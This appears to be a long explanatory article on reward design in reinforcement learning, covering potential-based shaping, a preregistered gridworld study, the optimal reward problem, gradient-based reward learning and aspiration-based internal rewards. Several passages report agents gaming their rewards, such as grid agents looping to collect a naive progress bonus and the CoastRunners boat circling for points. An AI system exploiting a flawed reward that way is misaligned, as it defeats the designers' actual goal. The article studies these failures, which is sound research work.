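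A constant shift can't give every move the right sign if potentials vary smoothly. With γ = 0.9, an agent that moves from a potential of 10 to a potential of 11 gets a shaping reward of 0.9 × 11 − 10 = −0.1, a penalty for making progress. Müller and Kudenko therefore used potentials that grow exponentially. If each step of progress raises the potential by 20 per cent, every such step earns a positive shaping reward, whether the potential goes from 1 to 1.2 or from 10 to 12.

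### A preregistered test with walls and lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how the choice of potential affects learning in 160 training runs, ten per condition. They preregistered the measures and statistical tests for the main comparisons. The agents had 324 steps to cross a 9-by-9 grid from one corner to the opposite one. In one task, a wall with a single opening blocked the way. In the other, the barrier was a line of lava with a single opening, and stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. The map changed every episode.

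The agents saw only the area around them, either 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 squares, and had no memory. They learned with PPO, a widely used algorithm that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. Each run lasted three million steps, and only the reward differed between conditions:

- The sparse reward gave up to 1 for reaching the goal, with slightly less for slower routes.
- The straight-line potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by its value at the start.
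- The shortest-path potential was the same, except that it measured distance along the shortest route around walls and lava.
- The naive bonus rewarded any reduction in straight-line distance and charged nothing for moving away.

Both potentials had the correct form, with the discount factor γ included and a value of zero at the goal and in the lava. The original theorem assumes the agent sees the full state, but the result also holds for agents with a limited view, because the shaping rewards cancel along every path. The only part that did not cancel was the potential left over when time ran out, which discounting reduced to about 4 per cent of its size.

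For the lava task, the learning score in this table is the success rate, from 0 to 1, averaged over all of training. The last column covers training episodes in the first 500,000 steps.

| View | Reward | Learning score | Final success rate | Runs that never learned | Share of early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | Sparse | 0.56 | 0.76 | 1 of 10 | 0.225 |
| 7 × 7 | Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.61 | 3 of 10 | 0.533 |
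| 7 × 7 | Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0 of 10 | 0.289 |
| 7 × 7 | Naive bonus | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10 of 10 | 0.077 |
| 5 × 5 | Sparse | 0.44 | 0.71 | 2 of 10 | 0.187 |
| 5 × 5 | Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.71 | 1 of 10 | 0.582 |
| 5 × 5 | Shortest-path potential | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0 of 10 | 0.430 |

The shortest-path potential beat the sparse reward with both views, though the result was borderline with the wider view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the narrower one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential did not differ detectably from the sparse reward with either view.

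The unshaped agents' mistakes suggest why. After about 100,000 steps, they rarely died, and most of their failures were timeouts. In 88 per cent of those timeouts, the agent had not crossed the lava line, because it had not found the opening. The shortest-path potential led agents through the opening, while the straight-line potential often led them towards the lava beside it.

The shortest-path potential also gave the agents information they couldn't otherwise get, since Khabibullaev and Dandekar computed it from the full map. They didn't test whether agents given the distance as an observation would have learned just as well, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of shaping from the benefit of knowing the map.

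On the wall task, the sparse reward already worked well, with a learning score of 0.89 for the wider view, and neither potential improved on it. With the narrower view, the straight-line potential lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.82 (p = 0.002). This is direct evidence that shaping can slow learning even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested whether shaping helps more when the agent sees less, but detected no such effect.

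None of the 20 agents with the naive bonus learned either task. An agent could step forward, turn round, step back and turn round again, collecting the bonus on every lap. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that repeating one such six-action loop forever gives a discounted total of about 2, while reaching the goal gives at most 1. These agents also had the lowest death rate on the lava task, because they spent their episodes going back and forth.

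### More deaths early in training

With the wider view, the straight-line potential raised the share of early episodes that ended in lava from 0.225 to 0.533. The shortest-path potential raised it to 0.289, even though agents with that potential learned fastest. Both increases were larger with the narrower view.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar attribute this to the rule that every final state must have a potential of zero. If all other potentials are negative, an agent gets a positive shaping reward of −Φ(s) for entering any final state, good or bad. With the straight-line potential, an agent halfway to the goal got a shaping reward of about 0.5 for stepping into lava, compared with at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal.

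The discounted shaping rewards in an episode add up to the same amount whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so only the task reward separates the two outcomes. An agent that has rarely or never reached the goal has little experience of that reward, while the shaping reward for entering the lava is large and immediate.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried to keep agents out of the lava by lowering the straight-line potential of squares next to it. This made no detectable difference to learning, and 56.3% of early episodes still ended in lava. An agent loses some reward when it approaches the lava but gets that reward back when it steps in, because the potential then rises to zero from a lower starting point. The lower potential can also discourage agents from using the opening, which has lava beside it.

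The death rates were not among the preregistered comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than the learning scores. But the increases were large and followed from the arithmetic of the shaping rewards. In a simulation these deaths waste only computing time, while with a physical robot they would count as damage. Making all the potentials positive would turn the reward for entering the lava into a penalty, but it would also penalise entering the goal.

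### Loops without a known cause

On the wall task with the narrower view, three of the ten agents trained with the shortest-path potential never learned. They moved in loops until time ran out in almost every training episode. None of the ten agents trained with the sparse reward failed in this way.

The per-step term seemed the most likely cause of the failures. Without discounting, it can add up to more than 3 over a full 324 steps, but only to about 0.1 in a successful episode of 20 steps. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out collected an undiscounted total of 2.51 to 2.77, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 for episodes that reached the goal.

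Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by adding 1 to the potential in ten new runs, so that standing still brought a small penalty instead of a small reward. Two of the ten agents still never learned, and the average looping rate across all ten runs was about the same as before (0.47, compared with 0.41). The average learning score was 0.61, compared with 0.65 before the shift and 0.94 with the sparse reward.

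The per-step term alone therefore doesn't explain the loops, and their cause remains unknown. One possible cause is that, with shaping, the part of PPO that estimates future reward has to learn V − Φ, but Φ depends on the agent's position on the full map, which the agent can't see. Another is that the software rescaled rewards during training, which may have distorted the shaping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested neither explanation. They also used only two small tasks and one set of PPO settings, so other learners may not loop in the same way.

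### When shaping saves experience

On the lava task, the useful potential directed exploration to the right place. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) worked out mathematically how much this guidance can reduce exploration. They start from UCBVI, an algorithm that gives rarely tried actions a bonus so that the agent explores everything. They assume that the designer has a rough estimate Ṽ of each state's optimal value and knows that the optimal value is at most β times Ṽ.

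Their version of the algorithm uses this upper limit to skip parts of the environment. Suppose β is 1.5 and the designer estimates that the best state behind the left-hand door is worth 0.2, so its true value can't exceed 0.3. If the agent can get 0.5 by going right, it soon stops using the left-hand door and never has to explore the rooms beyond it.

Gupta and colleagues measured learning by regret, the total return an agent loses by not acting optimally from the start. They proved that the main part of their bound on regret depends on the number of states the estimate can't rule out, not on the total number of states. In simulations, the estimate helped a lot in a maze where the agent started in the middle and half of the corridors were irrelevant, but much less in a single corridor that led only to the goal. Very poor estimates slowed learning.

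These results don't apply directly to potential-based shaping, because the algorithm uses Ṽ to scale exploration bonuses and cap value estimates, and never adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Gupta and colleagues also remark that designers rarely use pure potential-based shaping and mostly write rewards that can change the best policy.

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023), Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan tried to predict how much experience common algorithms need. They compiled 155 video game and grid world environments without random outcomes. In about two-thirds of them, an agent could act optimally just by choosing the action that would give the highest average return if all later actions were random.

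This led them to a simple search procedure. At each point, the agent tries every sequence of k actions, finishes each attempt with random actions, repeats this m times, and picks the action that starts the best sequence. With A possible actions, the effective horizon is

H = k + log_A(m)

using the values of k and m that find an optimal policy most cheaply. In an episode of T steps, the search then needs about T²Aᴴ steps of experience.

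Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each of an episode's 20 steps, and only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward. In the worst case, the agent needs about 10 million steps to have an even chance of finding that sequence. If every correct action earned an immediate reward, k = 1 and m = 16 might be enough, which would give an effective horizon of 5 and require 12,800 steps. Laidlaw and colleagues describe shaping as a way to turn the first kind of problem into the second.

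This explanation is incomplete, however. If the final potential is always zero and there is no discounting, the shaping rewards from a given state to the end of the episode add up to the same amount on every path. They change every action's score equally, so the search picks the same actions and needs the same number of trials as it would without shaping. Any change the effective horizon predicts must therefore come from potential left over at the end of an episode or from imprecise estimates of the horizon.

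Laidlaw and colleagues predicted how shaping would change the amount of experience needed, then compared their predictions with results on 77 shaped versions of 33 grid worlds. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. A simpler measure, which looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, had a lower correlation for PPO (0.20) but a higher one for DQN (0.70).

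The typical effect of shaping was modest, a factor of 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN, in either direction. These figures are the typical errors of three of the other measures, which ignore rewards and so predict no change, making their error equal to the size of the real change. The figures cover only tasks that the algorithm solved both with and without shaping, so they leave out any task where shaping determined whether the algorithm succeeded. The shaping also omitted γ, although the agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so the theorem didn't fully apply.

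Both lines of work assume that the designer knows something useful about the task. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) instead used the agent's current value estimates, multiplied by a number η, as the potential. When they tested this with DQN on 40 Atari games, scores improved by more than 10 per cent in 21 games and more than doubled in 5, but fell in 6.

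These results probably overstate what a designer should expect, because Adamczyk and colleagues tried six values of η from 0.5 to 10 and reported the best one for each game. Their proof of convergence also doesn't cover any of these values. With their discount factor of 0.99, the proof requires η to be below about 0.005, and the smallest value they tried was roughly 100 times that.

It's also unclear how such a potential helps, since it contains only what the agent has already learned. Adamczyk and colleagues show that for one simple learning rule, this kind of shaping has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by 1 + η. The rule they used on Atari was more complicated, but some of the improvement may have come from larger updates rather than better guidance.

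### Flawed objectives are preserved too

Suppose that on the four-state line the designer wants the agent to reach s4 but mistakenly gives an objective reward of 0.2 for each move that leaves it in s1. Staying in s1 forever returns 2, while walking to s4 returns 0.81. Shaping with a potential of minus the distance to s4 divided by 3 raises these returns to 3 and 1.81. Staying is still better by 1.19, even though s4 correctly has the highest potential.

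Potential-based shaping also preserves a bad objective, because the added rewards cancel in the same way. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the order of policies stays the same whether or not the potential is correct. In CoastRunners, the boat that circled in the lagoon would still score best by circling if the designer added a potential for progress along the course.

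A good potential can hide such a flaw for a while. Early in training, it may lead the boat along the course, so the designer may conclude that the reward works. The agent can then return to the lagoon as it learns how much the targets are worth.

Removing the flaw requires changing which policy is best. A potential-based reward can't do that, so the designer has to correct the objective reward itself or add a bonus that the guarantee doesn't cover.

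## Why an internal reward can serve the objective better than the objective itself

Even when the objective reward has no flaw, many agents never find the policy that is best under it, because they can't plan far enough ahead, can't observe enough of the world or have too little time to learn. Such an agent may score higher on the objective if it is given an internal reward with a different best policy.

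### The optimal reward problem

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, defines the designer's choice formally. An agent G with internal reward R acts in an environment M and produces a history h, which has an objective return U(h). The optimal reward function is

R* = arg max over R in 𝓡 of E[U(h) | G(R) acts in M]

The set 𝓡 contains the internal rewards the designer will consider, and R* is the one whose agent earns the highest objective return on average. The internal reward matters only through its effect on the history, so the designer can treat it like a learning rate, trying different settings and keeping the best. Singh and colleagues use the same definition but average over a range of environments.

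If 𝓡 includes the objective reward, then by definition R* does at least as well as the objective reward, so the question is how much better it does.

Sorg tested this on a grid where an agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or fish, worth 1. Eating worms is easy to learn, because the agent only has to find them and stay there. To catch a fish, the agent must pick up a worm and carry it past some walls to the fish without eating it. A Q-learning agent needed about 12,000 steps to learn to catch fish.

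Sorg varied the agent's lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and searched for the best internal reward for each lifetime. For comparison, he gave other agents the objective reward plus whatever constant worked best, since adding a constant changes how a Q-learner explores early on. Agents with the best internal reward did better at every lifetime. They switched from worms to fish when their lifetime reached 26,000 steps, while agents with the objective reward switched only when it reached about 40,000.

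For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best internal reward rewarded the agent for eating worms and penalised it heavily for eating fish, although the designer valued a fish 25 times as much as a worm. The agent could have learned to fish in that time, but its lifetime would have ended before it made up for the worms it missed while learning. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best internal reward favoured eating fish and penalised eating worms, which kept the agent from eating the worms it needed as bait.

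### Six kinds of agent

In "Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness", Sorg and colleagues separate the reward from an agent's other settings, such as its learning rate or planning depth. They then define six agents, each the best of its kind by the objective return:

| | Settings the designer already favours | Best settings the designer can afford | Best settings without any limit |
|---|---|---|---|
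| Objective reward | A | B | C |
| Best internal reward | D | E | F |

Moving right or down in the table widens the designer's choice, so performance can only stay the same or improve. Sorg and colleagues claim that in many environments E does strictly better than B, which means that a designer who has already tuned everything else can still gain by changing the reward. Their argument has three premises:

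1. Any agent that a designer can build for a complex task is bounded.
2. A bounded agent with the objective reward often falls short of the best possible behaviour, in a way that depends on the bound.
3. A reward chosen with that bound in mind can make up some of the loss.

The third premise is the least obvious. Sorg points out that an agent that is bad at maximising the objective will generally be bad at maximising other rewards too. But the designer gains even if the agent maximises the new reward badly, as long as its mistakes reduce objective return less than its mistakes under the old reward did.

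Sorg and colleagues also conjecture that the benefit vanishes for an unbounded agent, because it already maximises the objective. The 2010 paper states this as E and F performing equally well, but the reason it gives applies to C and F, the pair used in Sorg's thesis. The thesis version is close to true by definition, because the unlimited settings include every possible way of choosing actions from past experience, so C already behaves as well as any agent can.

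Comparing B with E would mean optimising all of an agent's settings, which is intractable. The experiments therefore compare A with D and show what a better reward does for an agent whose other settings stay fixed.

### Short-sighted planners

The first foraging experiment varied how far ahead the agent could plan. The agent's world is a grid of nine squares in three corridors, which connect only at the left. A worm lies at the right end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent sees the whole grid and learns a model of how its actions change the grid. The objective reward is 1 whenever the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise.

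The longest trip between two corridor ends takes six moves. The agent must then eat, and the reward comes one step later, so it has to plan eight steps ahead to foresee a reward from every location. If an agent plans fewer steps ahead, then when it is far from the worm it foresees no reward for any action and moves at random.

Sorg and colleagues used an internal reward that combined, with adjustable weights, the objective reward and the quantity 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. Repeating an action after two steps scores 0.5 and repeating it after ten scores 0.9, so the agent has a reason to try actions it hasn't taken recently.

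They searched for the best weights at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the agent doesn't plan, so it acts randomly whatever its reward. At depths 8 and 9 the objective reward was optimal. At the depths in between, the best internal reward did much better than the objective reward, and in some cases it matched or beat an agent that planned two steps further with the objective reward. A planner that checks every sequence of its five actions must check 25 times as many sequences to plan two steps further.

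This result fits the conjecture about unbounded agents. It also shows that an agent can be too limited to benefit from an internal reward, since the reward can't guide an agent that ignores it.

### Food the agent can't see

In the second experiment, the agent had no limit on its planning depth but could see the worm only when they were on the same square. Its model treated the current observation as a full description of the world, so it kept no record of which corridors it had already checked. Sorg and colleagues ran each agent for 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials. The last column shows the average reward multiplied by the number of steps.

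| Agent | Objective reward per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Objective reward | 0.0000086 | 2 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The agent with the objective reward did about 700 times worse than one acting at random. Suppose it finds its first worm in the top corridor. Its model then predicts that a worm may be there again, although the next worm always appears in one of the other two corridors. The agent returns to the top corridor and finds nothing, which lowers the predicted chance of a worm there, but not to zero. Since the model predicts no food anywhere else, the agent keeps going back. In a similar experiment with lifetimes of 10,000 steps, Singh and colleagues found that such an agent ate 1.1 worms on average, so it usually got stuck after the first.

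The designer cared only about eating, but the best internal reward gave eating a weight of 0.147 and neglected actions a weight of 0.989, almost seven times as much. With this reward, the agent searched the corridors systematically and reached 65 per cent of the unbounded agent's score, even though its model was still wrong about where the food was.

The unbounded agent kept track of which corridors it had searched since its last meal. In a world with three corridors, a designer could easily give any agent that much memory. The case for changing the reward is stronger in larger worlds, where tracking everything that might be true of the unseen parts quickly takes a lot of memory and computation.

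### Places the agent can't model

Two more experiments used worlds that the agent's model could not represent correctly. In one, the direct route to the food ran through a dark room of two squares that gave the same reading on the agent's location sensor. With the objective reward, the agent kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. In the other world, a fan on the direct route blew the agent away from the food, but in the agent's model the food's position had no effect on the agent's movement.

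The internal reward again included eating. It also penalised the agent for visiting places where its predictions had often been wrong, and gave a small bonus for actions it had seldom tried. Without that bonus, the agent might never have built a usable model, since every model is poor at first. The table gives the objective reward per step:

| Internal reward | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
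| Objective reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best reward found for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best reward found for the fan | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded weights (0.25, −1 and 0.05) | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best agent that avoids the trouble spot | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

With the internal rewards, the agent took the long way around the dark room. Sorg thinks an unbounded agent would probably walk through it, so 0.0903 is a lower bound on what is possible there. The rewards also worked in the world they weren't tuned for, and rounding the weights made little difference. But Sorg and colleagues built both worlds around the weakness the penalty was meant to correct.

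They therefore also used a standard test problem, Acrobot, in which a motor at the elbow of a hanging two-part arm must swing the tip above a line. The objective was to finish 50 episodes in as few steps as possible. The agent used Q-learning and divided its continuous observations into bins. The best internal reward was roughly h − 0.1, where h is the height of the tip. Heights range from −1 to 1, and the line is at 0.5. This internal reward beat the objective reward at every bin resolution except the coarsest. From many starting points, changing the reward helped more than changing the resolution.

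This reward suits the learner's limits and might not suit a more capable learner. The task has no discounting, so an agent that could hold the tip at 0.4 would receive 0.3 on every step and would maximize its total reward by never finishing.

### Why shaping can't replace these rewards

No fixed potential could have helped the agent that kept returning to an empty corridor. The agent plans optimally in its own faulty model, and the policy-invariance theorem holds for any transition probabilities, including wrong ones, so adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its reward would not change its plan. Singh and colleagues similarly argue that shaping can't produce the lasting change in behaviour this agent needed.

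Shaping can help a planner with limited depth, and Sorg showed that the optimal values are an ideal potential if depth is the planner's only limit.

However, a potential can only distinguish plans by where they end. Suppose one plan goes from s1 to s3 through s2, and another goes through s4 instead. Any potential adds γ²Φ(s3) − Φ(s1) to both. An unrestricted reward can penalize the route through s4, for example because the agent's predictions often fail there, as they did in the dark room.

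The route also matters for planners that estimate values from samples. UCT, a widely used planner, tries sequences of moves and averages the results, so bad moves in early samples distort its estimates. Sorg compared learned rewards with learned estimates of the value at the end of a plan, which are equivalent to potentials, for a UCT agent playing the board game Othello. Rewards that could depend on the route had an advantage when the agent looked 16 moves ahead, but little at 2 moves. At 32 moves, the best reward and the best end-of-plan estimate did not differ detectably. Sorg suspects that the sampling errors at that depth were too large for either to correct, since the agent tried only 100 sequences per decision.

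### Evolution as the designer

Singh and colleagues tested their evolutionary account of rewards on an agent that lived in a grid with two boxes. When the agent opened a box, it had one step to eat the food before the food escaped. In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes contained food only in the second half.

The experiment tested 54,000 reward functions. In the version where food appeared only in the second half of the agent's life, the best reward function gave the agent −0.05 on most hungry steps but only −0.01 when a box was half open, which made opening boxes worthwhile even when they were empty. The agent spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes. By the time food appeared, it had learned how to reach and open the boxes, and it ate more over its life than agents rewarded only for eating.

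The positions of the boxes differed between environments, so each agent had to learn them. The benefit of opening boxes was the same everywhere, so the reward function could include it from the start. Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ only in degree. Playing and eating are both rewarding because they tend to contribute to reproductive success, though playing does so less directly.

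Sorg cites a related argument by Samuelson and Swinkels about the fear of snakes, which often persists after someone learns that a particular snake is harmless. People are not very good at telling snakes apart, and a mistake can kill them, so a general fear may serve them better than their own judgement.

The box experiment shows that a reward for play can arise from selection for eating alone. It is weaker evidence about how curiosity evolved, because the researchers chose which features the reward could use and searched every possibility. The size of the reward also matters. In the 2009 experiment with food and water, Singh and colleagues found that every reward that outperformed the best eating-only reward penalised thirst, and that a penalty of 0.04 worked best. Under some other rewards, agents were free of thirst far more of the time but ate less.

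### Learning the internal reward by gradient

Exhaustive search is practical only for rewards with a few adjustable weights. The 2010 paper "Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent" introduced policy gradient for reward design (PGRD), which adjusts the weights during the agent's single run. A planner turns its reward into behaviour by a known calculation, so a program can calculate how each weight affects the probability of each action.

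Sorg gives the steps. The agent plans with its current reward weights β and gets a value Q(b) for each action b. It picks an action a at random, with probabilities μ(b) that favour higher values. It then receives the objective reward r and makes two updates:

z ← ξz + τ[∇Q(a) − Σ μ(b)∇Q(b)]

β ← β + α(rz − λβ)

∇Q is the rate at which a value changes with each weight. The bracket gives the weight changes that would have made the chosen action more likely, and z is a fading record of these changes over recent steps. When objective reward arrives, the weights move in the direction recorded in z. The number τ sets how strongly the agent favours higher values, ξ sets how slowly the record fades, and α sets how fast the weights change. The λ term keeps the weights from growing without limit.

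For example, suppose the agent is equally likely to enter a neglected corridor or return to a familiar one. Raising the weight on neglected actions by a small amount raises the value of the first choice by 0.9 times that amount and the value of the second by 0.1 times. If the agent enters the neglected corridor, the bracket for this weight is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If it finds a worm soon afterwards, the weight will increase.

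PGRD's extra time and memory grow only in proportion to the number of weights. If the agent plans one step ahead, PGRD becomes an existing policy-gradient method, and the "reward" is only a set of weights for choosing actions. On Acrobot, PGRD improved both agents that planned one step ahead and agents that planned seven. The seven-step agents did better, so planning added a benefit that adjusting the action weights alone did not.

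PGRD works only for agents that plan by looking ahead. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the idea to agents without a model of their environment. Such an agent learns by adjusting its policy's parameters θ, so the internal reward's parameters φ affect the objective through θ:

change in objective per change in φ = (change in θ per change in φ) × (change in objective per change in θ)

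The program first updates the policy using the internal reward. It then changes the internal reward in the direction that would have made that update improve the objective more. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues extended the approach to internal rewards learned over many lifetimes.

A later paper, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), replaces the real learner in this calculation with a simplified one that plans a few steps ahead. The resulting update doesn't need the gradient of the agent's policy, so it works with any reinforcement learning agent. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) instead keeps the learned reward consistent with the objective by minimising the distance between the motivations the two produce.

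Researchers now often treat the choice of reward as a bilevel optimisation problem, in which an inner loop trains a policy on a reward and an outer loop adjusts that reward. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) does this, but it evaluates the outer objective at an optimal policy for the inner reward, so its inner agent is not bounded in Sorg's sense. An unbounded agent would gain nothing from a different reward if the outer objective could serve directly as its reward, so the method is useful when the objective can't. According to *From Data to Rewards* (2025), the outer objective is often a signal of how well the policy is aligned with what people want. Such methods are used to find a reward that expresses the goal, rather than one that a limited agent can use, which is the purpose of Sorg's method.

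### The cost of finding the reward

The experiments compare agents after the designer has found a good reward, and don't count the computation needed to find it. In the box world, testing each of the 54,000 reward functions for a single life of 10,000 steps would take 540 million steps, and Singh and colleagues used more because they averaged over repeated lives. They also acknowledge that their Q-learner would have reached the best policy with a simple reward for eating, given enough time in an unchanging environment. A designer who needed only one such agent would do better to use those steps to train it than to search for a reward.

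Sorg acknowledges that his thesis does not account for this computation. He calls for a comparison with using the same amount of computation for the agent itself or for tuning its other settings.

The amount of computation needed to calculate the reward at each step also matters. Suppose the designer gives the agent 0 for the action that some chosen policy would take and −1 for any other. Even an agent that plans only one step ahead will then follow that policy perfectly, but only because the reward function computes which action the policy would take. A fair test would count that computation as part of the agent's.

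In some cases the search can clearly be worth the effort. The reward for neglected actions has two weights, takes little computation and reduces planning at every later step. A designer may also be able to reuse a reward, as the rounded weights from the dark room show, though one tuned to a particular learning algorithm may not suit another. PGRD doesn't need separate trial lives.

Sometimes a designer can also derive much of the reward from the agent's limits. Sorg considered an agent that tracks its uncertainty about the environment but is too limited computationally to plan for the value of learning more. He gave it a bonus based on the variance of its beliefs and proved that it then explores efficiently. The theory didn't give the best size for the bonus, so he still had to tune it by experiment.

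### Whether the reward is the agent's goal

Sorg and colleagues describe the internal reward as the agent's goal. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes this description for many trained systems. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. For example, an agent trained with rewards for eating pizza would be a reward optimizer if it chose the reward without pizza over pizza without the reward. Turner argues that training with rewards doesn't generally produce such agents. In a note added in 2023, he limited the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO.

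In some reinforcement learning methods, reward determines how training changes the policy, but the trained policy can choose actions without predicting or computing reward. It may end up with habits that earned reward during training rather than a desire for reward itself.

The foraging agents, by contrast, calculate at every step how much internal reward each plan would bring and choose the plan with the most. They will search a neglected corridor because searching it brings reward, whether or not they find a worm. It is reasonable to call reward their goal, and Turner's restricted claim doesn't cover them.

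The Q-learners in the fishing and box experiments are an intermediate case. They don't plan, but they choose actions by learned estimates of future reward, and they keep learning throughout their lives. *Two Notions of a Goal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the process that shapes an agent's dispositions from the process by which it acts on them. If training stops before the agent is put to use, only the second continues, but in an agent that never stops learning, like these Q-learners, both happen at the same time.

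Turner's objection therefore doesn't undermine the optimal reward problem, which requires only that the reward affect the agent's behaviour. A designer can choose a reward for its effect on learning without assuming that the agent will want it.

Whether the agent keeps planning with its reward affects what the designer can expect in a new environment. When Sorg and colleagues moved the dark-room reward to the world with the fan, the agent learned a new model, planned again with the same reward and found its way around the fan. A policy trained in the dark room and then frozen would have kept only the responses learned there, so the designer could not have used the reward to predict its behavior.

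## The trade-off between objective reward and experienced reward

In the optimal reward problem, the designer judges an internal reward only by the objective return it produces, so an agent given the best internal reward may collect little of it. *The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) reports this effect in simulations and describes it as a trade-off between an agent's performance and its happiness.

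People soon get used to improvements in their lives and keep comparing what they have with what they want. Both habits make people less happy, so it is hard to see why evolution would have favoured them. Dubey and colleagues propose that the same habits help an agent learn.

### A reward with expectations and comparisons

At every step, their agents receive an internal reward with three parts:

f = w₁r + w₂[r − Q(s, a)] + w₃(r − ρ)

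The first part is the objective reward r. The second part, Expect, subtracts Q, the agent's current estimate for the action it took, from r, so food brings less reward once the agent has learned to predict it. This part is often negative because Q estimates all future reward, while r covers only one step. The third part, Compare, subtracts a fixed standard ρ, the aspiration level, from r, so any reward below ρ becomes a loss.

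The designer chooses ρ and the three weights. Dubey and colleagues tried every combination of weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 1,330 reward functions, together with a range of aspiration levels. They also tuned each agent's learning rate and rate of random exploration. They tested every candidate on 100 versions of each world and kept the one that earned the most objective reward. All the agents were Q-learners with a discount factor of 0.99 and Q-values that started at zero.

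The basic world was a 7-by-7 grid with walls. Food lay in one corner region, and the agent started in the opposite one. Each step on the food gave an objective reward of 1. Two poisoned squares gave −1, and two "sinkholes" gave no reward but held the agent in place 95 per cent of the time. Each move had a one-in-ten chance of going wrong.

| World | Lifetime in steps | Objective only | Expect only | Compare only | Expect and Compare |
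|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay on the food | 2,500 | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent jumps to a random square after each meal | 12,500 | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Agent can stay, but food moves every 1,250 steps | 5,000 | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison raised the average objective total by more than half in the first world, doubled it in the second and tripled it in the third. Expectation alone produced a clear improvement only when the food moved.

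The extra gain from combining the two when the food moved is less certain, because it is only about two standard errors and Dubey and colleagues scored the agents on the same 100 grids they had used to choose the rewards. Reusing the grids favours rewards with more settings to adjust, but the gap between comparison and the plain objective is too large to explain this way.

### How an aspiration level drives exploration

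Dubey and colleagues illustrate the effect on a line of four states. It resembles the line from earlier sections, except that the agent can also stay where it is and the task doesn't end at s4. Food at s4 gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends there.

With an aspiration level of 0.95, the agent gets −0.95 in s1, so its estimate for s1 falls below zero. Its estimate for s2 is still zero, so it moves there. The same thing happens in s2 and s3. At s4 the agent gets 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, its first positive reward, and it stays. If an agent has only the objective reward, its estimates all stay at zero until it finds the food, so it wanders. If it picks among its three actions at random, it needs 18 moves on average to reach the food.

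The aspiration level, ρ, affects total objective reward and total experienced reward differently. Objective reward is highest at an intermediate level. If ρ is too low, such as −0.1, an empty square gives the agent a reward of 0.1 and it has little reason to look further. If ρ is too high, every state the agent has visited looks bad, and it can settle on a poor policy for a while.

Experienced reward falls as ρ rises. Leaving aside the weight w₃, which only changes the scale, a comparison agent that lives for T steps experiences a total of

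objective total − ρT

The reported averages then give these totals for the best comparison agents:

| World | Best ρ | Objective total | ρT | Experienced total | Experienced total, objective only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay on the food | 0.9 | 2,097 | 2,250 | −153 | 1,322 |
| Agent jumps after each meal | 0.05 | 772 | 625 | 147 | 383 |
| Food moves | 0.9 | 2,669 | 4,500 | −1,831 | 840 |

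In each world, the comparison agent ate more but experienced less reward. Dubey and colleagues conclude that a designer must trade objective reward against experienced reward, and that the most successful agents tend to be moderately unhappy. In the second world, the agent was unhappy mainly at the start, and its total experienced reward ended above zero.

### Agents that avoid food

In a larger, 13-by-13 grid, where food was harder to find, the agent using Compare alone earned 103 on average, while the agent using both Expect and Compare earned 130. To find out why, Dubey and colleagues removed the poison and sinkholes and sent the agent back to its starting area after every meal. By step 8,000, the Compare-only agent was visiting some empty squares beside the food more often than the food itself. From one adjacent square, it had learned to take three steps to reach food that was one step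 away.

They attribute this to the agent developing an aversion to food. Each meal sent it back to the start, where it received another negative reward. This kept lowering its estimate of the start's value, which made eating less and less attractive.

They reproduced this on the four-state line by sending the agent back to s1 after each meal and setting ρ to 0.6, three times the best level. The agent's policy was optimal at step 20. At step 60 the agent preferred "left" in s1 and "stay" in s2, but by step 100 its policy was optimal again.

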